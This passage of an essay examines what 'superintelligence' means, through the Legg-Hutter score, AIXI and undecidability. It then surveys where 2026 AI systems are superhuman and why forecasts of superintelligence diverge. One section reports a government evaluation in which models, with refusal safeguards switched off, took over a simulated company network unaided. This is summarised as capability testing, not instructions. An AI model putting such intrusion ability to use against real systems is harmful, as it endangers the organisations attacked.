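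Claiming that a machine beats people in every domain still requires a list of domains. If the list is long enough, a critic could always find a domain where the human wins, such as knowing the nicknames in one family. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid needing a list by including every task that a computer could pose.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and reduced them to one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns, after each one, an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

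One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Exams, chess games and business negotiations can also be described in terms of actions, observations and rewards.

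The score adds up an agent's performance over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, treated as a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
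- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for about a thousandth and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to the score because it gives environments different weights. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give simple ones more, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example. A polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. When patterned environments carry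 more weight, an agent that finds patterns scores higher than one that does not.

With three toy environments the sum is easy to do by hand. The bit counts are far too small to be realistic.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simple game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second simple game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

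The specialist scores about 0.017 and the generalist about 0.091, although the specialist plays perfect chess and the generalist cannot play at all. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

They are less sure how people would score. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. This is a problem for defining superintelligence by the score. A program could conceivably outscore every human by being quick at vast numbers of small abstract games, yet be unable to run a shop. Bostrom's definition, which covers only the domains that people are interested in, would exclude such a program.

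The appeal to Occam's razor is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The success of simple explanations in science does not by itself justify counting success in a simple world a thousand times as much as success in a world ten bits more complicated.

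### AIXI and the limits of any intelligence

The agent with the highest possible score is, by definition, AIXI, which Hutter devised before he and Legg published the score. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives each a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of complexity. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action under the remaining hypotheses, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process.

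In the coin game, AIXI's hypotheses would include fair coins, coins biased towards heads, and coins that follow a repeating pattern. After a long run of double heads, it would assign more probability to bias and guess two. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up, and stops exploring when it has nothing useful left to learn.

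No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the complexity K in every case. AIXI is still the theoretical upper end of the scale, and its properties show what even a perfect intelligence could not do.

A machine more intelligent than people in general could not outperform them in every environment. Even AIXI, which has the best average performance across environments, does worse than a less intelligent agent in some of them. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot whoever says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

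AIXI begins in ignorance and has to learn from what it observes. No mind can make fewer prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments, but AIXI still makes a few. When a fixed rule generates a sequence of digits, the number of AIXI's wrong guesses is at most some multiple of the length of the shortest program for the rule. Because AIXI has to learn from observation, a large language model that has already read much of the internet could beat a newly started AIXI on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data, and that AIXI would then do better than the language model as the range of tests widened.

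Other limits hold under any theory. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, measurements have finite precision, and an experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biological processes. Some kinds of mathematical problem have no general method of solution. A superintelligence would therefore be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But these limits are too general to settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

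Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. AIXI gives only part of an answer. The top of the scale is above any person, but the theory doesn't show how close a physical machine could get. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary computable agents can come as close to the top as one likes, using an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a stored table. The table would be absurdly large, and because AIXI is uncomputable, nobody has a general way to fill it in. There are also algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but in their brute-force versions the computation needed for each equal gain in intelligence rises very steeply.

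### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its language, so the Legg-Hutter score needs a reference machine, a basic computer on which all the programs run. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because adding a translator of fixed length lets a program for one machine run on another. If the translator takes 20 bits, no complexity rises by more than 20 bits, which is trivial for a program a million bits long.

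A difference of 20 bits matters for the score because it can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the toy example, suppose the new reference machine has the rules of chess built in. Chess now takes 2 bits, and the two simple games take 6 and 8. The specialist's score rises to about 0.25 and the generalist's falls to about 0.01, so the ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed.

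Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that without some such restriction the effect has no limit. They start with any computable policy, such as one that does nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it takes up most of the total weight. Doing nothing then scores almost as high as any agent can. By a similar construction, an AIXI built for one reference machine can score almost as low as possible when its intelligence is measured with another.

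Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their conclusion is more persuasive because Hutter invented AIXI and helped to invent the score. The reference machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One researcher tried to rate machines by how easily others could simulate them, and found that the calculation never converges. Choosing a reference machine means choosing weights, so the score has the same problem as the averages for Machine A and the professional.

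Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another by doing at least as well in every computable environment. Such dominance would guarantee a rank at least as high on every reference machine. If two agents ever earn different rewards, they must at some point act differently, and there is always an environment that from then on rewards the weaker agent's choice and punishes the other agent's choice. The man with the ten-dollar notes is roughly such an environment.

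So dominance needs a limited list of tasks, and the universal measure, which was meant to make a list unnecessary, needs a choice of weights. Genewein and colleagues mention that the score could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. That loss is acceptable for comparing machines with people, because nobody worries about being outwitted in an environment that only rewards doing nothing.

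### Could anyone tell whether a machine was superintelligent?

A concept can make sense even if no test for it always works. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no test can identify superintelligence in every case, and that people may not even know when it has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others do not, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

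The reasoning relies on the halting problem, which Turing and Alonzo Church showed to be unsolvable in the 1930s. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it will eventually stop. If someone had a perfect test for superintelligence, they could take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, behaves exactly like some known superintelligence. If T never stops, the new program never gets past running T. Testing the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do that for every T, so a perfect test cannot exist.

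Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that this works only if intelligence depends solely on which outputs follow which inputs, and not also on speed. T might stop after a billion years, and a program that takes that long to answer its first question is arguably not superintelligent, however good the answer. Fox suggests that few people would have found ChatGPT very intelligent if it had taken a year to reply to each query. He conjectures that intelligence always involves some limit on time. If so, Rice's theorem does not apply, and whether a general test could exist remains an open question.

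Legg and Hutter would disagree with Fox about speed. They deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain. Chalmers also denies that speed alone adds intelligence. On their view, the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is more likely to hold. Fox's view fits ordinary usage better, since most people would hesitate to call a mind brilliant if its answers always came too late to use.

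Little of practical importance depends on who is right. Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that works for all possible programs, and people may still be able to judge a particular one. Nobody can solve the halting problem in general, but any programmer can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. No test can confirm that a sequence of digits is random, since it might contain a pattern nobody has thought to look for, but statisticians test sequences for many patterns and learn a good deal from the results.

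### How much unevenness the concept can bear

Bostrom's definition does not require strict dominance, only superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) depicts a hypothetical superintelligence that exceeds humans in 17 of 20 domains. When a machine does not lead in every domain, the weight given to each domain matters again, but how much it matters depends on the size of the lead.

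Suppose that such a machine is 10 points ahead of people in each of the 17 domains and 30 points behind in each of the other three. If all 20 count equally, it is 4 points ahead on average. It ranks below people only if the three exceptions get more than a quarter of the total weight. If it is 60 points ahead in the 17 domains, the exceptions would have to get more than two-thirds. The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition therefore matters, because a machine with a large enough lead ranks above people under almost any weights that a reasonable person would choose.

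Averaging across domains assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which is not always true. The number of weaknesses matters less than whether the machine's other abilities depend on the skills it lacks. A machine that surpassed people at everything except recognising faces, judging wines and telling jokes would still be formidable. One that could not remember the previous day, form a plan or notice its own mistakes might be unable to use its other abilities for anything that took longer than a day.

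Superintelligence in the strict sense passes these tests as long as it refers to a list of domains that people care about and means a wide lead in nearly all of them, with no crippling weakness. The AI Futures Project's method of measuring the lead in each field separately is compatible with this. Chalmers's highest level, which he defined by the gap between a human and a mouse, is harder to defend. Measuring that gap requires a common unit of distance, and nobody has found one that does not depend on a choice of weights. The loose sense is the most vulnerable to Kelly's objection, because it covers models that, like Machine A, rank above or below people depending on the weights.

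## In which domains are AI systems already superhuman?

The AI systems of late 2026 resemble Machine A, the imaginary system whose scores ranged from 20 to 95. They outperform the best people in the world at several kinds of technical work, but they are noticeably weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. Fewer had been solved from 1992 to 2025, and the record for a single year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times the old record. djbinder attributes the surge to AIs and to people working with heavy AI assistance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann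 hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers.

An earlier result of Alpöge's concerns the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which is about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another reverses it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). A rule's Jacobian determinant describes how much the rule stretches or squeezes space around each point. It is 1 everywhere for the first rule. According to the conjecture, a polynomial rule can be reversed by another polynomial rule whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that on 19 July 2026 Alpöge presented a rule for three numbers that breaks the conjecture, and said he had discovered it using the model Claude Fable 5. Finding such an example took 87 years, but checking it takes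 only algebra. One works out the determinant and then confirms that two different inputs give the same output.

Counterexamples, which computers can hunt for by trying huge numbers of candidates, appear to be a minority of AI's results in mathematics. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they make up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released at once on 6 October. About 63 per cent of the results solve the problem completely, and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

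Few of these results have any immediate use. One is a method for computing the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. In theory it needs fewer steps than the standard method, but the margin is so small that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not expect anyone to adopt it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) adds that anyone who dwells on this impracticality misunderstands how mathematical progress eventually reaches the rest of science.

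OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so its model failed on about nine in ten. Such failure rates usually stay hidden, because companies announce their solutions but not their failed attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao raised this issue in a 2026 lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid it. Bloom chose 68 open problems, for their interest and difficulty, from the hundreds associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AIs each had $300 to spend per problem and had to write their answers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, settled two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and the other four AIs settled none.

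These failures don't show that AI is worse than people at such problems, since every person who had tried the 68 had failed too, and $300 would pay a mathematician for only a few hours. But lists of open problems favour AI, because they leave out everything that people have solved. The First Proof challenge corrects for this by using research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in the second round got six or seven out of ten. Specialists could therefore still answer some research questions that no AI in the test answered correctly. That round was in June, at the start of the six months that djbinder counted, so it is a poor guide to the models of December.

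In this one subject, AI has come close to Genewein and colleagues' bar for ASI, which is to outdo a whole field of experts in a fraction of the time. The world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians resolved fewer of the most-discussed problems in more than thirty years than were resolved in these six months. The match is loose, though, because mathematicians also worked on thousands of other questions, people helped with some of the AI results, and the models could draw on mathematics written long after 2010.

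### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 research calculations from specialists, all with unpublished answers that were impossible to guess. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The agents received no hints and were tested once with web search and once without.

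| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent ran only once in each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Astra with web search cost an average of $2.33 per problem.

One of the problems is to find the Page time, a milestone in how information leaves a black hole, in a four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, rework its equations and solve them numerically. Someone who co-wrote that paper needed about a day to adapt his calculation, and the researchers estimate that the few other people able to do it would have taken several days. Gemini and GLM, when they could search the web, found the right formulas but used the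 five-dimensional versions unchanged, while Astra solved the problem correctly.

The researchers first thought that Astra had made several more mistakes, but when they checked with the specialists, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the specialists' own solutions were wrong. Faulty answer keys are a wider problem in this field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert re-grading that exposed broken evaluations and found the leading benchmarks nearly saturated. With web search, Astra's one real failure was a puzzle that required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it. No agent solved that puzzle in either condition.

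Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now calculate as well as world experts in their own specialties, and over a wider range than any one person can cover. The high scores without web search suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

The problems mostly extend a known result by known techniques, and supervisors often give such exercises to new graduate students. Physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions to ask about them, and turn those questions into calculations. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher switches to an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues have found agents poor at this. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents tended to dwell on details that people find dull. They present these remarks as their own experience, which they have not measured and others may not share.

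### Breaking into a company network

Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

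Some of the conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, while a real company's security staff might notice an intruder within five hours. The institute had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, which makes the result a poorer guide to what members of the public could do with the models, but not to the models' ability.

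Winning every time shows that the models can do the job, but to call them superhuman at it, we would also need to know how a team of professionals would do against the same network with the same head start. The models are almost certainly cheaper, since $168 buys perhaps an hour of a professional's time. Genewein and colleagues mention a more direct, though still rough, comparison with people. Thousands of programmers have worked on the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, yet OpenAI's systems found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in it and drafted repairs for them.

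### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig in a year, before language models could help. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun into Rust, a language that catches many memory errors before a program runs. The translation covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days.

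*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once to move Bun from Zig to Rust. One agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The finished program passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. The developers later found 19 things that no longer worked and say they have fixed them all. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three developers would have needed about a year. If he is right, Claude worked about a hundred times as fast as one developer.

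That estimate comes from an interested party. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him. Translation also suits AI unusually well because, unlike designing something new, it starts with an old program that specifies exactly what the new one must do and tests that quickly show whether it does it.

The software developer Tom Lockwood later checked on the project in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). He found that by 27 July Bun still had no official release in Rust, although it had rarely gone a month without a release before. Over 18 days, the number of open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475, or about 67 a day. A test edition of the new version was available, and Anthropic's own coding tool already ran on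 it. But the backlog suggests that the agents were proposing changes much faster than the project could deal with them. Claude's hundredfold speed therefore applies to writing the code, while the whole job of producing and maintaining the software went much more slowly.

### Where the same systems are weak

Chandra and colleagues also describe some odd mistakes by the agents that did so well in physics. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra failed on three problems that it had solved with web search, and it wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. With web search, Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data given in the question. On another problem, it kept hitting its output limit and never gave a valid answer, though it solved that problem without web search.

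An early mistake can also spoil the work that follows, especially in longer projects. GLM 5.3, the weakest of the five agents when all had web search, did better without it, largely because of a set of linked problems. With web search, it got a sign wrong near the start of the set and carried the error through the rest.

Mistakes do more harm in some kinds of work than in others. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects a faulty proof at once, but someone who asks about a drug's side effects may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

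It is harder to say how well current systems learn on the job. In a 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. The newer successes do not show whether its successors are better at this, because a model starts afresh on its twelfth attempt at Zero Energy, just as it does on an unrelated physics problem. The Bun port lasted 11 days, which is too short to show how much a model would learn from a year in the job.

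### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. Tao (2026), one of the medallists, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

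The medallists explain that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would study the solution, give talks about it and simplify it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, leaving no time to identify the new ideas or credit the earlier work behind them. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas, and that one generation of mathematicians would no longer teach the next.

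The declaration is mostly about human understanding and does not deny that the machines have insight, but it does weaken the common inference that whoever proves a famous theorem understands the subject deeply. That inference worked for people because they had hardly any other way to prove one. A machine might do it by remembering nearly everything ever published, or by making thousands of attempts. Legg and Hutter's point about programs written to pass IQ tests also applies.

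Some of the AI solutions seem to contain real ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses to OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique of his. It replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. He found the technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers extremely different, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". People invented the technique, but the model successfully applied it to new problems, which usually counts as understanding when a person does it. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, which assumes that the papers contain such ideas.

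In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that standards of understanding change. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He says it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, as it sometimes does with human work. Nguyen works for a company that builds these systems, but his example is fair, because mathematicians accepted the classification long before AI could prove anything of interest.

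If one judges intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does, what matters is whether a machine has the abilities that come with understanding in people, regardless of whether it has an inner sense of understanding. These abilities include asking good questions, building a theory, and explaining an idea so that a student can use it, all of which people can test. The physicists' remarks about taste suggest that AI systems are worse at these things than at solving problems. The results of 2026 therefore justify calling AI superhuman at settling mathematical questions that someone has already stated, which is only part of what a mathematician does.

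### Which sense of the word these systems meet

Applying the levels in Morris and colleagues' grid to each ability separately gives a rough comparison. Each level below is for the best current system at that ability.

| Ability | Level that the evidence supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Settling open mathematical problems | Superhuman | People helped with some results |
| Research calculations in physics | Virtuoso, and superhuman in breadth | Only 50 problems and one run |
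| Breaking into a company network | At least Competent | Nobody was defending the network |
| Translating a large program | Superhuman in speed | The human time is Sumner's estimate |
| Choosing research problems | Below Expert | Based on researchers' impressions |
| Learning on the job | Unclear | None of these tests measures it |

Systems with this profile easily fit the loose sense of "superintelligence". The leading models of 2025 arguably did already, and since then AI has become better than any living person at many more things.

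These systems are not superintelligent in the strict sense. Physicists still have to choose the problems and set the direction, and a machine far better than them at nearly everything would not need that help. The table also leaves out most of what people use their minds for. In its strongest rows, a computer can check the answer quickly by verifying a proof, comparing a number or running a test. No such check exists for calming a frightened patient or keeping a company going through a bad year, so success at easily checked tasks is weak evidence about tasks like these.

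These weaknesses may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, succeeded in every run it completed.

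## Why do researchers disagree about whether it will be built soon?

Researchers who agree on everything AI systems had done by late 2026 can still disagree by half a century about when superintelligence in the strict sense will arrive. Some doubt it will ever arrive, but most of the disagreement is about speed. That disagreement depends largely on whether AI research is gaining resources faster than it is getting harder.

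### Why people are probably not the limit

The human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and grow from a single cell. Its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip performs billions of steps in that time. Computers face none of these restrictions, and no known law of physics limits intelligence to the level that evolution reached in people.

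Digital minds also have advantages that no amount of training could give a person. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned. If an AI spent a month learning how one port handles customs forms, its owner could have it working in 500 ports that same afternoon, whereas a human clerk would have to train 500 colleagues. The copies could then pool what they learn, and identical copies could even share the changes that learning makes to their internal numbers. The owner could also pause a copy, back it up, move it to another computer or run it on faster chips. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

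These advantages grow as computers improve, which is one reason Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs are counted. They also report a counterargument from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that because people take in and give out information slowly, they have to compress what they know into deep models of the world and of each other. A machine that can take in vast amounts of text may not need such models, and so may never form them. The advantages are hard to dispute, but they are mostly advantages of quantity, and many copies of a mediocre system could share everything they know without any of them having a good idea.

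### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might get from the median human level to superintelligence. All four could happen at once, and progress on one could help the others.

The most familiar is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance has improved along fairly regular curves as these inputs grew, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. But computing power achieves little without good methods. A chess program that tried to examine every possible continuation would make little progress, and strong programs win because they select the moves worth examining. Running a trained model for longer on a problem also helps, but in today's models the benefit levels off fairly quickly.

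Researchers could also change the methods. They are already trying to give models a working memory that doesn't run out and the ability to keep learning after training. Some such additions are probably necessary even for AGI. A more radical change, such as a new type of network or chips that imitate neurons, might bring larger gains, but nobody can predict when someone will have the right idea.

Superintelligence might instead come from many human-level models working together. If individual models never get past the human level but computers keep improving, companies could run millions of copies, each much faster than a person, and organise them into firms or markets. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to 10,000 people, but an AGI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee.

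This route doesn't require any single model to be a genius, which makes it hard to rule out. But it depends on how capable individual models are when they stop improving. A million people of average mathematical ability would probably not prove a theorem that specialists had failed to prove for a century. Human groups also benefit from differences among their members, and it is unclear how much a million copies of one model would differ. Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems a group of copies could solve.

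The remaining route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to produce better AI by improving the code and the chips, or by generating data for its successors to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero generated its own data, mastering chess by playing against itself and learning from the games. A group of AIs could also specialise and use the resources they save to create further specialists. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather his food. AI already helps to write research code, tune new models and design chips, which are weak forms of recursive improvement. Nobody knows how strong the process will become, because there is no earlier case to extrapolate from.

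### How fast effective compute is growing

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Together, these trends give annual growth of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold.

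The first two trends together give 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The figure for algorithms is less certain, and another estimate is six instead of three. The table shows how much the assumptions matter over ten years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded estimate | 10 | 10 billion |
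| Unrounded estimate | 11.25 | About 32 billion |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 | About 33 trillion |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | About 3.4 million |

Spending is the trend least likely to last. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, an industry that spent $100 billion this year would be spending more than $900 trillion a year after ten years, several times what the world economy produces annually.

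Genewein and colleagues also consider what happens if spending stops growing. They cautiously assume that the cost of running a given AI then falls to a quarter of its level each year. Work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford to have AI rewrite a program the size of Bun, even if no company ever built a better model. This is the most secure part of the forecast, but it covers only cheaper versions of systems like today's. They would become a superintelligence only if large groups of them could do what no single one can.

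None of these figures measures intelligence. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds one point on some scale of ability, ten years at the rounded rate adds ten points. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same ten years multiplies it by ten billion. Scaling curves have predicted the results of larger models well over limited ranges, but they sometimes fail, and nobody knows which pattern will hold for abilities that no machine has yet.

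### Why progress might slow down

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues against the idea that self-improving AI would improve faster and faster until it was far more intelligent than people. Growth rarely keeps accelerating for long, so anyone who predicts that it will needs strong evidence, and he thinks the standard arguments provide little. He expects good ideas to become harder to find as the field matures, slow stages of research to hold up the fast ones, hardware to reach physical limits, and extra computing power to bring smaller and smaller improvements. In computer chess and weather forecasting, for example, steady gains have required exponential increases in computing power.

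Thorstad's target is a rapid explosion. His arguments would not exclude a superintelligence that people built gradually over a century.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to do it. Chalmers's version of Good's argument depends on a link between the two, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design better AI. Walsh also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that the problems AI systems must solve to improve further may get harder faster than the systems get better. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy grants that diminishing returns set in soon after the first easy gains. But progress could still level off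 far above the human level.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives exact conditions for a mathematical singularity, in which ability becomes infinite within a finite time. The generations of AI must get shorter quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total, and the gains from each generation must add up to infinity. Even very large gains per generation therefore produce no singularity if the generations don't shorten quickly enough, while modest gains can if they do. Suppose that generation *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to the machines' ability. The first generation takes a year and adds 1, and the hundredth takes about three and a half days and adds 0.01. All the generations together take about 101 years, but their gains add up to infinity.

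Building and training a successor always takes some time, which rules out a true singularity, but a rapid, finite rise in capability might still produce a superintelligence. Much of the argument is therefore about how far AI could shorten each round of research.

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company might provide 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or otherwise after little more than a year of growth in effective compute.

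The reply is stronger than it may look, because an 18-fold increase over about 45 years is only 7 per cent a year. If AI made chip research ten times as fast, the difficulty would also rise ten times as fast, and the number of researchers would have to almost double each year. Effective compute has been growing much faster than that.

Experiments are harder to speed up than thinking and programming. Suppose a research project takes ten months, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the project would still take just over four months, making it only about two and a half times as fast overall. Better researchers might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, and many experiments on AI need only a computer. Still, a large training run takes time, and a new chip factory takes years. Genewein and colleagues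 agree that such delays would dampen recursive improvement.

Progress speeds up if effective research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress, and slows down if it grows more slowly, so a small error in either growth rate can reverse the forecast. Suppose that effort grows by 40 per cent a year. If difficulty grows by 35 per cent a year, the pace of progress doubles in about 20 years. If difficulty grows by 45 per cent a year, the pace halves in about the same time. Nobody can measure the future growth in difficulty to within ten percentage points, and both rates may themselves change, so researchers who expect progress to speed up and those who expect it to slow down can defend their forecasts with the same data.

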